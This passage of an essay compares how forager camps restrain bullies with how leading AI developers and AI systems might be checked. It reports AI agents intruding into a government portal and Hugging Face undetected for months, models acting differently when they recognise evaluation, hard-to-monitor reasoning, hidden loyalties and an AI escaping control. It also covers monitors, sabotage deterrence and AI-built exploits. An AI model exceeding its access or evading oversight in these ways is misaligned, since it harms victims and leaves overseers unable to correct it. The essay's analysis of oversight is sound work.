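| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | General capability | 93 days |
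| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model | General capability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models behind US ones | General capability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |

A single measurement of the lag needs care because it depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3 because 29 days had passed. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. These figures show no clear trend. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

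AISI's tests show that the gap between open and closed models varies with the type of task, even within hacking. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But it warned that the result did not predict whether they would match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

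The next results were mixed. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but still well behind the leading US models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, place the newer GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months before they wrote. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker and has reason to stress the dangers of open release. However, their lag is only a little shorter than Barry's estimate, and both suggest that followers needed about half a year to match even an unusually large jump.

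The true gaps are probably wider than these figures. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Comparisons on unpublished test questions have also suggested that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from outside hosts running the open models badly.

Companies also reserve some of their strongest hacking capabilities for selected users. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI describes such a head start as time for defenders to prepare, which is a good use of it. But for several months, a company and its chosen partners have an ability that everyone else lacks, and a company with worse intentions could use that time to attack.

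### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months doesn't show how much stronger the leader is. Suppose that some capability doubles every D months, and that a follower reaches each level L months after the leader. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

ratio = 2^(L / D)

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2 raised to the number of doublings the leader has made since it was at the follower's current level. With a four-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the leader is twice as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month and the lag stays at four months, the leader is 16 times as capable.

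| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

If these ratios were fighting abilities, matching a leader 16 times as strong as each follower would take four equal followers under the square law and 16 under the linear law. Matching a leader 128 times as strong would take 12 under the square law and 128 under the linear law. Only a handful of companies are near the front, so at short doubling times even a loyal coalition of all of them might be too weak.

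The formula works only for a quantity that can meaningfully double, such as the amount of work a system can do in a day. The ECI is not such a quantity, because a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of 80. Its frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Even on this index, a lag in time and a gap in capability can give different impressions. Edwards and Emberson's average lag of four months goes with an average gap of 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. This is probably because the frontier moves in jumps, so a follower can match a fairly recent model and still be far below the newest one. Eight points is also roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

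The formula also assumes that followers go through the same speed-up as the leader, only later, which might not happen. If the leader speeds up using a system it keeps to itself, the lag grows too. But followers can learn from the leader's published work and train their own models on the outputs of its models, a method called distillation. That shortens the lag but leaves them dependent on a source the leader can try to close.

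### A capability gap is not a gap in force

A trailing model can still do serious damage. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model inferred the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases. A malicious page could have read the files and stolen the saved passwords of anyone who loaded it in a vulnerable browser, even if they clicked on nothing. The attack took about $1,000 of computing.

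This is close to the Hadza arrow, because the attacker needs only a flaw that the victim hasn't yet fixed, not a better model than the victim has. Attacks are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run against its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

But parity requires the others to be able to hurt the strongest party, and an ability to harm ordinary browser users does not show that they can. A leading AI company has better tools for finding its own flaws, and it can fix its own systems without waiting for the public to update. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there is weak evidence that an attack on a well-guarded target would work. Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels of a test based on flaws in the Chrome browser. Cheap offensive tools might therefore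 leave most people vulnerable to each other while the party that most needs restraining stays safe.

AI is not the only source of force. A country whose models trail a rival's by seven months still has its army and any nuclear weapons it already had, while a company that trails has nothing comparable. A capability ratio of two could therefore matter very little between states and a lot between firms. It could also matter a lot if the leader were just capable enough to break into a system and the follower fell just short.

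### Whether one party could outgrow the rest

If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, a small lead might not stay small. Researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies how advanced AI could change the world, have examined when such a process would feed itself. Suppose that AI software becomes r times doubled in capability (r doublings) whenever the total research effort behind it doubles. Call that total C, so that capability is proportional to C^r. If AI systems do the research, new effort arrives in proportion to their capability, and with suitable units

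dC/dt = C^r

When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, growth slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the AI researchers improve. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, until something such as computing power for experiments runs short.

Accelerating growth makes a lead dangerous. Forethought has also considered whether a single country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way, without conquering anyone. Imagine a leader of size 1.2 and ten followers of size 1, so that the leader is 12% of the followers' combined size. If all of them grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays 20% bigger than each follower forever. But if each one's growth rate is proportional to its own size, which is the equation above with r at 2, the lead widens. Each follower has reached only 3 when the leader reaches 6, and only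 5 when the leader reaches 30. When the leader reaches 54, each follower is at 5.4, so the leader is as large as all ten together.

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and they leave out much that would help the followers. Ideas leak, companies sell their products abroad, and factories and power stations take time to build however good the software is. The result would also reverse if the ten followers could merge their efforts perfectly, because they would start at 10 against the leader's 1.2 and pull ahead. A coalition could therefore outpace the leader only if it combined its research early.

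The evidence so far does not look like a self-sustaining loop. A loop that was already driving progress should have made the frontier of the ECI curve upwards, but the frontier has followed a straight line for about two years. That line is steeper than the 6 points a year that Epoch finds for models without reasoning training, so the new training methods sped up progress without making it continually accelerate. Epoch also gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the institute. The lead has also kept passing between companies, which we would not expect if a loop had been carrying one company away from the others.

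This is better evidence about the recent past than about the next few years. A straight line on a constructed index could hide rapid growth in something the index measures poorly, and public scores don't cover systems that companies use only internally. A fast enough feedback loop could also turn a short lead into a large advantage. A leader seven weeks ahead of its rival would have a threefold advantage if the doubling time were one month, and a 128-fold advantage if it were one week.

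### Mutual sabotage as an equalizer

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because they would fear that it might succeed or lose control of what it had built. Rivals could begin by spying, then covertly interfere with training, and then attack data centres or their power supplies, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in roughly this position, and they want governments to make it more stable by, for example, making clear how they would escalate and building data centres away from cities.

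The proposal resembles the Hadza balance more than the square law. A trailing state can act without matching the leader's AI, because it only has to sabotage a large, stationary building that needs a lot of electricity. Under the lag formula, a trailing state that stops the leader's progress for four months while continuing its own closes a four-month gap, whether that gap amounted to a factor of 2 or 16. But if the leader keeps a copy of its best model and rebuilds, the trailing state has only delayed the leader and may have to strike again.

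Critics, including researchers at the policy institute RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas here a state would have to strike first, on its own judgement that a rival was getting too close. That moment is difficult to spot, and the state could start a war over an ordinary training run or wait until the rival's systems may already be able to defend themselves. The rival can also spread its work over many sites or put it underground. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres may not be believable, because carrying it out could be worse for the attacker than falling behind.

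Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfectly clear lines or certain knowledge. Rivals have many ways to spy on large AI projects, and a leader that can't be sure where the line is has reason to stay well short of it. They also think the alternatives are worse. Their reply is stronger on uncertainty than on timing. A leader unsure of its rivals' limits may well be cautious while progress is slow, but rapid self-improvement would give the rivals less time to notice, decide and act, just when each week mattered most.

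Even if the threat works, it protects fewer parties than forager weapons do. Every Hadza man has a bow, but only a few states could credibly threaten another major power's data centres. Companies, smaller countries and ordinary people would depend on those states to use the threat for everyone's benefit. The threat also works best against a project with a known owner and location. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control and was running on thousands of machines in many countries might have no owner to deter and no single site to attack.

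## Shared information about who is gaining power

Rivals must know about a project before they can sabotage it, just as people other than a bully's victims must know about him before the camp can restrain him. Mobile foragers notice such behavior easily because they live in full view of each other. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner 2005) describes open camps of 20 to 40 people who share their food widely, so others soon notice a hunter who hides meat or orders people about. Anyone who wasn't there hears about it through gossip. Most criticism stays within the camp, but Wiessner found that news travels further when people have humbled a big shot, partly because others enjoy the story.

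### Knowing, and knowing that the others know

Someone who hears through gossip that a man has been threatening people may not know who else has heard. If someone complains about him openly, everyone present can tell that the others heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose that it takes six of a camp's ten other adults to make a bully back down. Anyone who joins a successful attempt gains 1, anyone who joins a failed attempt loses 4 because the bully takes revenge, and anyone who stays out gets 0. If p is the chance of success, joining pays when

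p − 4 × (1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 80%. Now suppose that all ten have noticed the bullying, but each thinks that any other person has only an even chance of having noticed. Even if a member assumes that everyone who noticed will act, he needs at least five of the other nine to join him, and the chance of that is exactly 50%. He stays out, and so do the other nine, although all ten know what the bully is doing.

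Telling each of them in private that the others have noticed would not be enough, because each would still suspect that the other nine doubt one another and will stay at home. A complaint in front of the whole camp settles these doubts at once. It makes acting together a reasonable choice, though ten people who all expect the others to hang back will still hang back.

The Ju/'hoansi can inform a whole camp simply by complaining aloud. Wiessner describes evenings when one person's loud complaint broke the silence and reached every hearth. An Mbuti can do the same by haranguing everyone from the middle of the camp.

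### What public criticism achieved

Wiessner took notes on 308 conversations in four camps in Botswana in 1974 and two villages in Namibia in 1996 and 1997. She included every conversation among more than three people during blocks of three or four hours, except those in which people were drunk. People criticized someone in 171 of the conversations and praised someone in 22.

People made most of this criticism openly. In 69% of cases the target was present or within earshot, and in another 21% close relatives were there and would pass it on. In the remaining 10%, people were gathering support to confront the target later. Individuals usually criticized relatives who neglected them, but in all 29 cases of big-shot behaviour the critics were a coalition, which Wiessner defines as three or more people. People with a reputation for strength, many of them persuasive speakers or good hunters, attracted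 about twice as much criticism as average members, and weaker people criticized them to their faces.

| Outcome | Lone critic (43 cases) | Coalition (128 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response | 63% | 30% |
| Group opinion rallied against the target | 0% | 34% |
| Target made amends or considered it | 9% | 14% |
| Target defended himself or herself | 14% | 2% |
| Others told the critics to stop | 9% | 6% |
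| Refusal to share, departure or ostracism | 2% | 10% |
| Violence | 2% | 3% |

Coalitions got a visible response much more often than lone critics did, but the whole difference comes from cases in which opinion rallied against the target. This puts pressure on him but does not yet change his behaviour. Lone critics and coalitions also dealt with different offences, and one offence could set off several conversations, so the percentages are only a rough guide to which kind of criticism works better.

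A single round of criticism seldom visibly changed anyone's behaviour. Of 124 cases of group criticism that Wiessner examined for harms and benefits, 18 led the offender to reform or promise to, while 11 had bad consequences for the critics, such as strained relations or a pause in sharing. Some offenders responded later. One respected leader listened in silence to complaints that he was acting like a big shot and not sharing meat. He then remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, killed it and gave the meat away. Another village leader survived months of attempts to depose him. Everyone knew the complaints against him, but they also knew how useful he was. Whenever his reputation was about to reach a new low, he killed a large animal and shared it, or performed brilliantly for tourists.

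Open criticism also gives people a chance to reject false accusations. The Ju/'hoansi attributed about 6% of the complaints to pure jealousy, and others eventually told those accusers to be quiet.

There is some evidence of this pattern outside the Kalahari. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* found that reputational punishment correlates with egalitarianism and with the absence of food storage. Damaging reputations may help keep societies equal, or it may work best in societies that are already equal. Wiessner thinks the Ju/'hoansi's informal methods would not be enough in a larger, less mobile society.

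### Why larger groups may lose track

To know who is gaining power, people must follow how each member stands with each of the others. Ten people make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 40 make 780. Caticha, Calsaverini and Vicente (2018), in *Phase transition from egalitarian to hierarchical societies*, built a model around this burden. Each member carries a mental map of the group. A link between two people on the map means that he knows how they stand with each other, whether as allies, enemies or neither. Where a link is missing, he has to guess from the chain of links that connects them, as in "the friend of my enemy is my enemy", and longer chains lead to more mistakes. The cost of a map is

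cost = N + α × L

N is the number of links a person remembers, and L is the average length of the shortest chain between two people. α stands for cognitive capacity, because a person with a high α can remember more links to avoid mistakes.

The formula implies a simple threshold. Forgetting one link from a complete map saves 1. It also lengthens that pair's chain from 1 to 2, which raises L by 1 divided by the number of pairs. In a group of n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so remembering everything is worthwhile if

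2α / (n(n − 1)) > 1

Below this threshold, the best map is a star, in which a group member remembers only how one central person stands with everyone else. If α is 90, a member of a group of 13 does best to track all 78 pairs. Adding one more person raises the number of pairs to 91, and the star becomes the better map.

The model therefore predicts more hierarchy in larger groups and less among members with greater cognitive capacity. Caticha and colleagues use it to explain why human ancestors may have become more equal as their brains grew, and less equal again when farming enlarged their communities. The simulations also show a middle range in which different people become central for a while. The step from the map to society rests on the assumption that people who picture everyone as equally connected will not tolerate an upstart, while people who picture a star, with one person at the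 center, will accept a chief.

Gossip can spread deference to a leader as easily as complaints about him, and in this model it doesn't preserve equality. Members gossip by copying each other's beliefs about who is connected to whom. When the group is too large for them to track these connections, frequent gossip leads them to agree on the same central person, which would make a chief's position more secure.

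Caticha and colleagues compared the model with 248 cultures from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database that codes societies by features such as community size and class. On a stratification scale from 0 to 2, communities of fewer than 100 people averaged 0.37 in harsh environments and 0.80 in mild ones. Communities of more than 1,000 averaged 2.0 in harsh environments and 1.45 in mild ones. The direction of these differences fits the model's prediction that size affects stratification more in harsh environments. But only three cultures were both large and in a harsh environment, including the Inca. Large communities also usually had farming, stored food and armies, any of which could explain their hierarchy.

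In Gavrilets and colleagues' model, by contrast, larger groups form alliances more readily. The difference arises because they hold awareness, the share of conflicts each member learns about, fixed at every group size, so a member of a group of 40 learns of twice as many conflicts as a member of a group of 20. If people could follow only a fixed number of conflicts, awareness would halve whenever the group doubled, and the larger group would be further from lasting equality because the loss of awareness would outweigh the gain in size.

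Better information doesn't always favour the weak. Huang and Wu (2022), in *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies*, model animals that meet in pairs and either fight or yield over something valuable. By convention the lower-ranked animal yields, but animals can follow the convention only with opponents they remember. With ample memory, total payoff is highest under a complete pecking order, in which no animal needs to fight. If each animal can remember only one other, total payoff in a small group is highest when all the others yield to a single despot. The animals can't form coalitions, so they can use their knowledge only to avoid fights they are supposed to lose.

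Neither paper applies these models to AI, so doing so here is an inference. The leading AI developers are few enough to keep track of each other, though they are hard to watch for other reasons. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, could be too numerous to track. A thousand agents make 499,500 pairs, far too many for human supervisors to follow unaided.

### What outsiders can see inside a laboratory

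Wiessner recorded 26 complaints among the Ju/'hoansi about families or groups who camped apart or went off to distant land while signalling that visitors weren't welcome. Coalitions made all 26. The critics mainly cared about sharing and land rights, but a group that lives apart is also harder to watch. AI companies routinely work out of public view, and they can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do.

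METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, examined one such company, Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate drew on unreleased models, three of which had finished training since July. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that anyone looking only at public models could still have believed the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The straight line on Epoch's public index is therefore weaker evidence against a feedback loop than it seemed.

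Companies may also tell the public less than they tell an evaluator. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

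METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the material was commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster. Both reasons suit Anthropic, but the second is a real difficulty that foragers don't have. Foragers can tell each other that someone is a bully without helping anyone else to bully, but details of exactly how one developer speeds up its research may help others do the same.

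*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in publicly released models.

### When the company itself does not know

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the government in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* counts this disclosure among a wave of admissions that followed the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

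In the Australian case, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for roughly two months. After OpenAI found out, there was a further delay before the government whose portal was involved knew. In a forager camp, the victim of a bully usually knows at once and can tell everyone that evening. Nothing suggests that this agent was trying to gain power, but if an agent were, such delays would matter greatly, because a fast-improving system could be several times as capable by the time its victim learned of the intrusion.

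Developers watch for such behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that many models write before they act. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of its newest model has become harder to monitor. Written reasoning can fail as a warning if it omits what drives the model's behaviour. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. Foragers can't read each other's minds either, but they see how a man behaves every day, including when he thinks no one important is looking. An AI company has to record and check its systems' actions deliberately, and a loyalty hidden in a model during training might not show up in its reasoning or actions until it mattered.

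### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. These "embedded" evaluators could see a model during training and internal use, whereas outside testers usually see it shortly before release.

By October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. OpenAI announced four pilots in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes the terms for Apollo, and *Announcing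 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, describes the terms for Transluce.

| Evaluator and company | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, subject to narrow redactions that METR may publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
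| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions, for four months | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of alignment after training, for six weeks | Its own assessment of those tests |

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI's terms support his argument, since an evaluator who can ask only agreed questions may never learn of a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

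Another concern is whether evaluators are independent of the companies they assess. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models.

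Governments and rivals need a public finding to act together, preferably one they can check. If an evaluator learns something in confidence, only one more party knows it. METR's report on Anthropic gave everyone its conclusion at the same time, as when a whole forager camp hears a complaint, but anyone who wanted to dismiss it could point to the missing evidence. The right to describe what a company withheld is valuable because it at least makes the omission common knowledge, so outsiders can jointly press the company to disclose the rest.

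### Legal duties to disclose

A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, so legal duties could be a more dependable source of information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Illinois SB 315 provides for outside audits. The European Commission can request information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models.

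These duties address different parts of the problem. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Australian intrusion, it might have cut the wait between August and September to a few days. It would not have shortened the two months before that, because a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't discovered. An audit could help with detection by checking whether the company's records and monitoring are good enough to reveal an intrusion. An information request lets a regulator ask for what the company would not have volunteered, but only once the regulator suspects something. In all these cases the information may reach only one authority, and whether other governments, rivals and possible victims hear about it depends on what that authority publishes or passes on.

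### AI as a help to the weaker parties

AI could also make monitoring easier. Caticha and colleagues suggest that technology that helps people process information could raise their effective cognitive capacity and so favour equality. In their model's terms, a regulator with AI tools could follow many more relationships than its staff could alone. It might search millions of records of agents' actions, compare a company's public claims with its private data, or spot several agents working together. However, the capacity needed rises with roughly the square of the group's size, so ten times as many agents would require about a hundred times the capacity.

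There are signs of this, but little evidence yet of how well it works. One of METR's two evaluations at OpenAI will examine whether the company's monitoring systems can recognize dangerous behaviour by its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies give METR access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. That may make a small organization more effective, but it also makes METR depend on tools from the companies it checks. If a company keeps its best model to itself, the evaluator has to use a weaker model to look for deceptive behaviour by the stronger one. Monitoring tools built on the same model as the agents they watch may also share their blind spots.

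A weaker party can sometimes detect a break-in without having the better model, because checking a record for signs of a break-in can be easier than carrying one out undetected, especially if the record is complete and the intruder can't alter it. Weaker parties might therefore gain more from secure access to such records than from a slightly better model. Reliable records would also help any agreement to slow down, because each party could check whether the others were keeping to it.

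## Getting the weaker parties to act together

Reliable records can show everyone that one party is gaining power, but somebody still has to act on them. When a forager camp stops a bully, everyone benefits, including those who took no part. The danger falls on the people who confronted him, especially whoever spoke up first. Cheng (2020), in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, likewise describes how the group shares the gains from leveling while individuals risk retaliation and injury.

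A man who eats other people's meat and never shares his own is a free rider. A man who shares his meat but leaves others the burden and danger of punishing those who don't is a second-order free rider. A camp full of second-order free riders could agree on its norms and still have nobody to enforce them.

### When staying at home pays

Suppose again that it takes six of a camp's ten other adults to make a bully back down. This time everyone gains 1 if he does, whether or not they took part, and joining costs 0.2 in effort and risk. One member's choice matters only if exactly five of the other nine join. With fewer, the attempt fails anyway, and with more, it succeeds without him. Joining therefore pays when

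chance that exactly five others join > 0.2

If each of the others is 50% likely to join, the chance that one member's joining decides the outcome is about 25%, and he should join. If each is 30% likely to join, the chance falls to 7%, because too few will probably turn up. If each is 90% likely, it is less than 1%, because the others will almost certainly manage without him. Common knowledge can remove the fear that nobody else will come, but not the temptation to rely on everyone else.

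### How foragers make acting cheaper

Foragers usually start with sanctions in which participants lose little, such as jokes and gossip. If joining means a loss of 0.05 instead of 0.2, it is worthwhile in this example whether the others are 30%, 50% or 70% likely to join. Mild sanctions also show how much support a harsher one would have. Ronay (2025), in *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, calls people's reluctance to act first the "first-mover problem" and argues that negative gossip eases it by letting people find like-minded others before they expose themselves.

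Violence is always risky, so people talk it over first. When all ten agree to act only if everyone takes part, any one of them can stop the attempt by refusing. Each then chooses between gaining 1 while losing 0.2 and gaining nothing, so nobody can leave the work to the others. Unanimity also means that nobody has to face the bully alone. However, it gives everyone a veto, including any friend of the bully.

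Acting together can also spread the blame. Richard Lee recorded how a !Kung community killed /Twi, a man who had killed several people. They ambushed him in daylight, the men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died both men and women stabbed the body with spears. His relatives could hardly single out one killer for revenge, and everyone could see who had taken part.

In feuding societies, having one of the offender's own relatives kill him poses the least risk to everyone else, though that relative may be the person who least wants to do it.

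The closest AI counterpart to such a relative is probably a system's developer, though this is an inference. A developer can shut down its own system without attacking anyone, whereas an outsider might have to break into the developer's computers. An AI-equipped company or state has no developer that can shut it down. Its own staff could stop it most easily, but it needs fewer of them as AI systems take over their work.

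### Why a bystander might help the victim

After modelling with colleagues how alliances form, Sergey Gavrilets asked why a selfish bystander would help a bully's victim. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), he points out that the usual explanations of cooperation, such as reciprocity and punishment, don't apply directly to groups that are already hierarchical.

In Gavrilets's model, group members compete for resources and differ in fighting ability, so stronger members take resources from weaker ones and have more offspring. He shows that, under fairly general conditions, every other member gains if someone prevents such a transfer. This benefit is greatest in small groups. Over generations, it can favour an inherited tendency to side with victims, but only if coalitions are very effective against bullies. Once that tendency spreads, inequality within the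 group falls sharply.

A simple example, not taken from his paper, shows how a bystander can lose from a theft that leaves his own food untouched. Four members have 2 units of food each, and each one's score in competition is the square of the food he has. Each scores 4 out of 16, a share of 25%. A bully then takes one unit from a victim. The bully scores 9, the victim 1, and the two bystanders still score 4 each. The total rises to 18, so each bystander's share falls to 22%. In a group of 20, the same theft would reduce a bystander's share only from 5% to 4.9%. The bystander loses because concentrated food is worth more in competition than scattered food. If scores rose in proportion to food, the theft wouldn't affect him.

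Science on Religion's *The evolution of egalitarianism* (2013) quotes Gavrilets as calling the benefits of helping "direct but delayed". These benefits may explain how helping could evolve without altruism, but they don't remove second-order free riding, since a bystander gains just as much if someone else helps. The model needs coalitions to be so effective because a gain of a few per cent wouldn't outweigh the risk if helping were dangerous.

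AI companies could have a similar interest in each other's survival. If the leader took over a small rival's computers and researchers, the remaining companies would face a stronger leader even though they had lost nothing themselves. But in an industry with many companies, each might find the harm to itself too small to justify fighting the takeover.

### Experiments on removing dominant leaders

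In *Banding together to avoid exploitation*, psychologists Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2024) tested whether followers oppose dominant leaders. They compared leaders who rely on dominance with leaders who rely on prestige, whom people follow freely out of respect for their skills.

In their first study, 352 students at a Dutch university played the executive committees of advertising firms, in 58 groups of four to seven. Each group's leader wanted the committee to approve a merger. The researchers gave this role to 28 students who had scored higher on dominance (wanting authority over others) than on wanting admiration, and to 30 with the reverse pattern. The other members had private goals that they could achieve only by forming coalitions. After negotiating, everyone voted by secret ballot. Leaders tended to get about a third of a vote more against them, out of a possible five, for each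 extra point they had scored on the seven-point dominance scale. The effect is modest, and the researchers measured what leaders said they liked, not how they behaved during the negotiation. Voting down a merger is also much milder than removing someone from power.

The second study put 400 online workers under an imaginary leader called Anton, who would decide their bonuses. Half of them read an introductory note in which he boasted and threatened to throw people off the project. The others read a friendlier one. They could replace him only if all three workers in a group wanted to, and if the attempt failed he would learn who had opposed him. On a scale from 1 to 7, the wish to replace him averaged 4.25 for the bossy Anton and 2.00 for the friendly one. But before answering, the workers also saw messages from invented colleagues. One complained about the bossy Anton's threats, while the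 friendly Anton's workers read a cheerful line about helping each other. Some of the difference may therefore come from hearing a colleague object, which makes the effect of Anton's own behaviour harder to judge.

The third study used real conversations. Ronay and colleagues recruited 494 people in pairs for a game in which players could put money into a common pot. The researchers would triple the pot, and in three of the seven rounds the leader could divide it as he liked. Each pair read a description of a dominant or a prestigious leader and then had five minutes to chat privately. They could accept him, move to another group, send him a message or vote to reject him. A rejection needed both votes, and a lone opponent again risked retaliation.

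Of the 129 pairs with a dominant leader, 27 jointly rejected him, while none of the 118 pairs with a prestigious leader did. In 22 of the 27 pairs, the partners had explicitly agreed in the chat to reject him. In another 17 pairs, only one partner voted against the leader, and in five of these the other had broken an agreement to do the same. At least 27 pairs (the 22 plus these five) therefore agreed to remove the leader, and about one in five of those agreements failed, even though each involved only two people.

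These results show that dominance provokes joint resistance and that private talk helps people organize it. They also show that people often put up with dominance, since 102 of the 129 pairs did not remove the dominant leader. But the studies provide little evidence about second-order free riding. Every vote was necessary, so nobody could count on others to remove the leader, much as in a forager camp that acts only by consensus. The game also stopped after the vote, so no leader took revenge.

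### When people put up with a dominant leader

People tolerate dominant leaders more readily when they feel threatened. Ronay reviews studies in which support for such leaders rises during conflict between groups, during economic uncertainty, and when researchers ask people to imagine a terrorist attack. A leader therefore has a reason to exaggerate outside dangers. An AI company or government could similarly use a race with a foreign rival, by arguing that anyone who restrains it at home is helping the rival.

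Dominant individuals can also keep a coalition from forming. Cheng lists three ways: they set their own allies on dissenters, restrict information and weaken the bonds between subordinates. Ronay gives the example of Chinese censors, who removed social media posts that encouraged people to act together but did not systematically remove criticism of the state or its leaders. Gary King and colleagues (2013) found this by collecting millions of posts before the censors could delete them. A government with capable AI systems could remove such posts faster and also read private messages, which would make even the gossip that precedes a coalition dangerous for the people sharing it.

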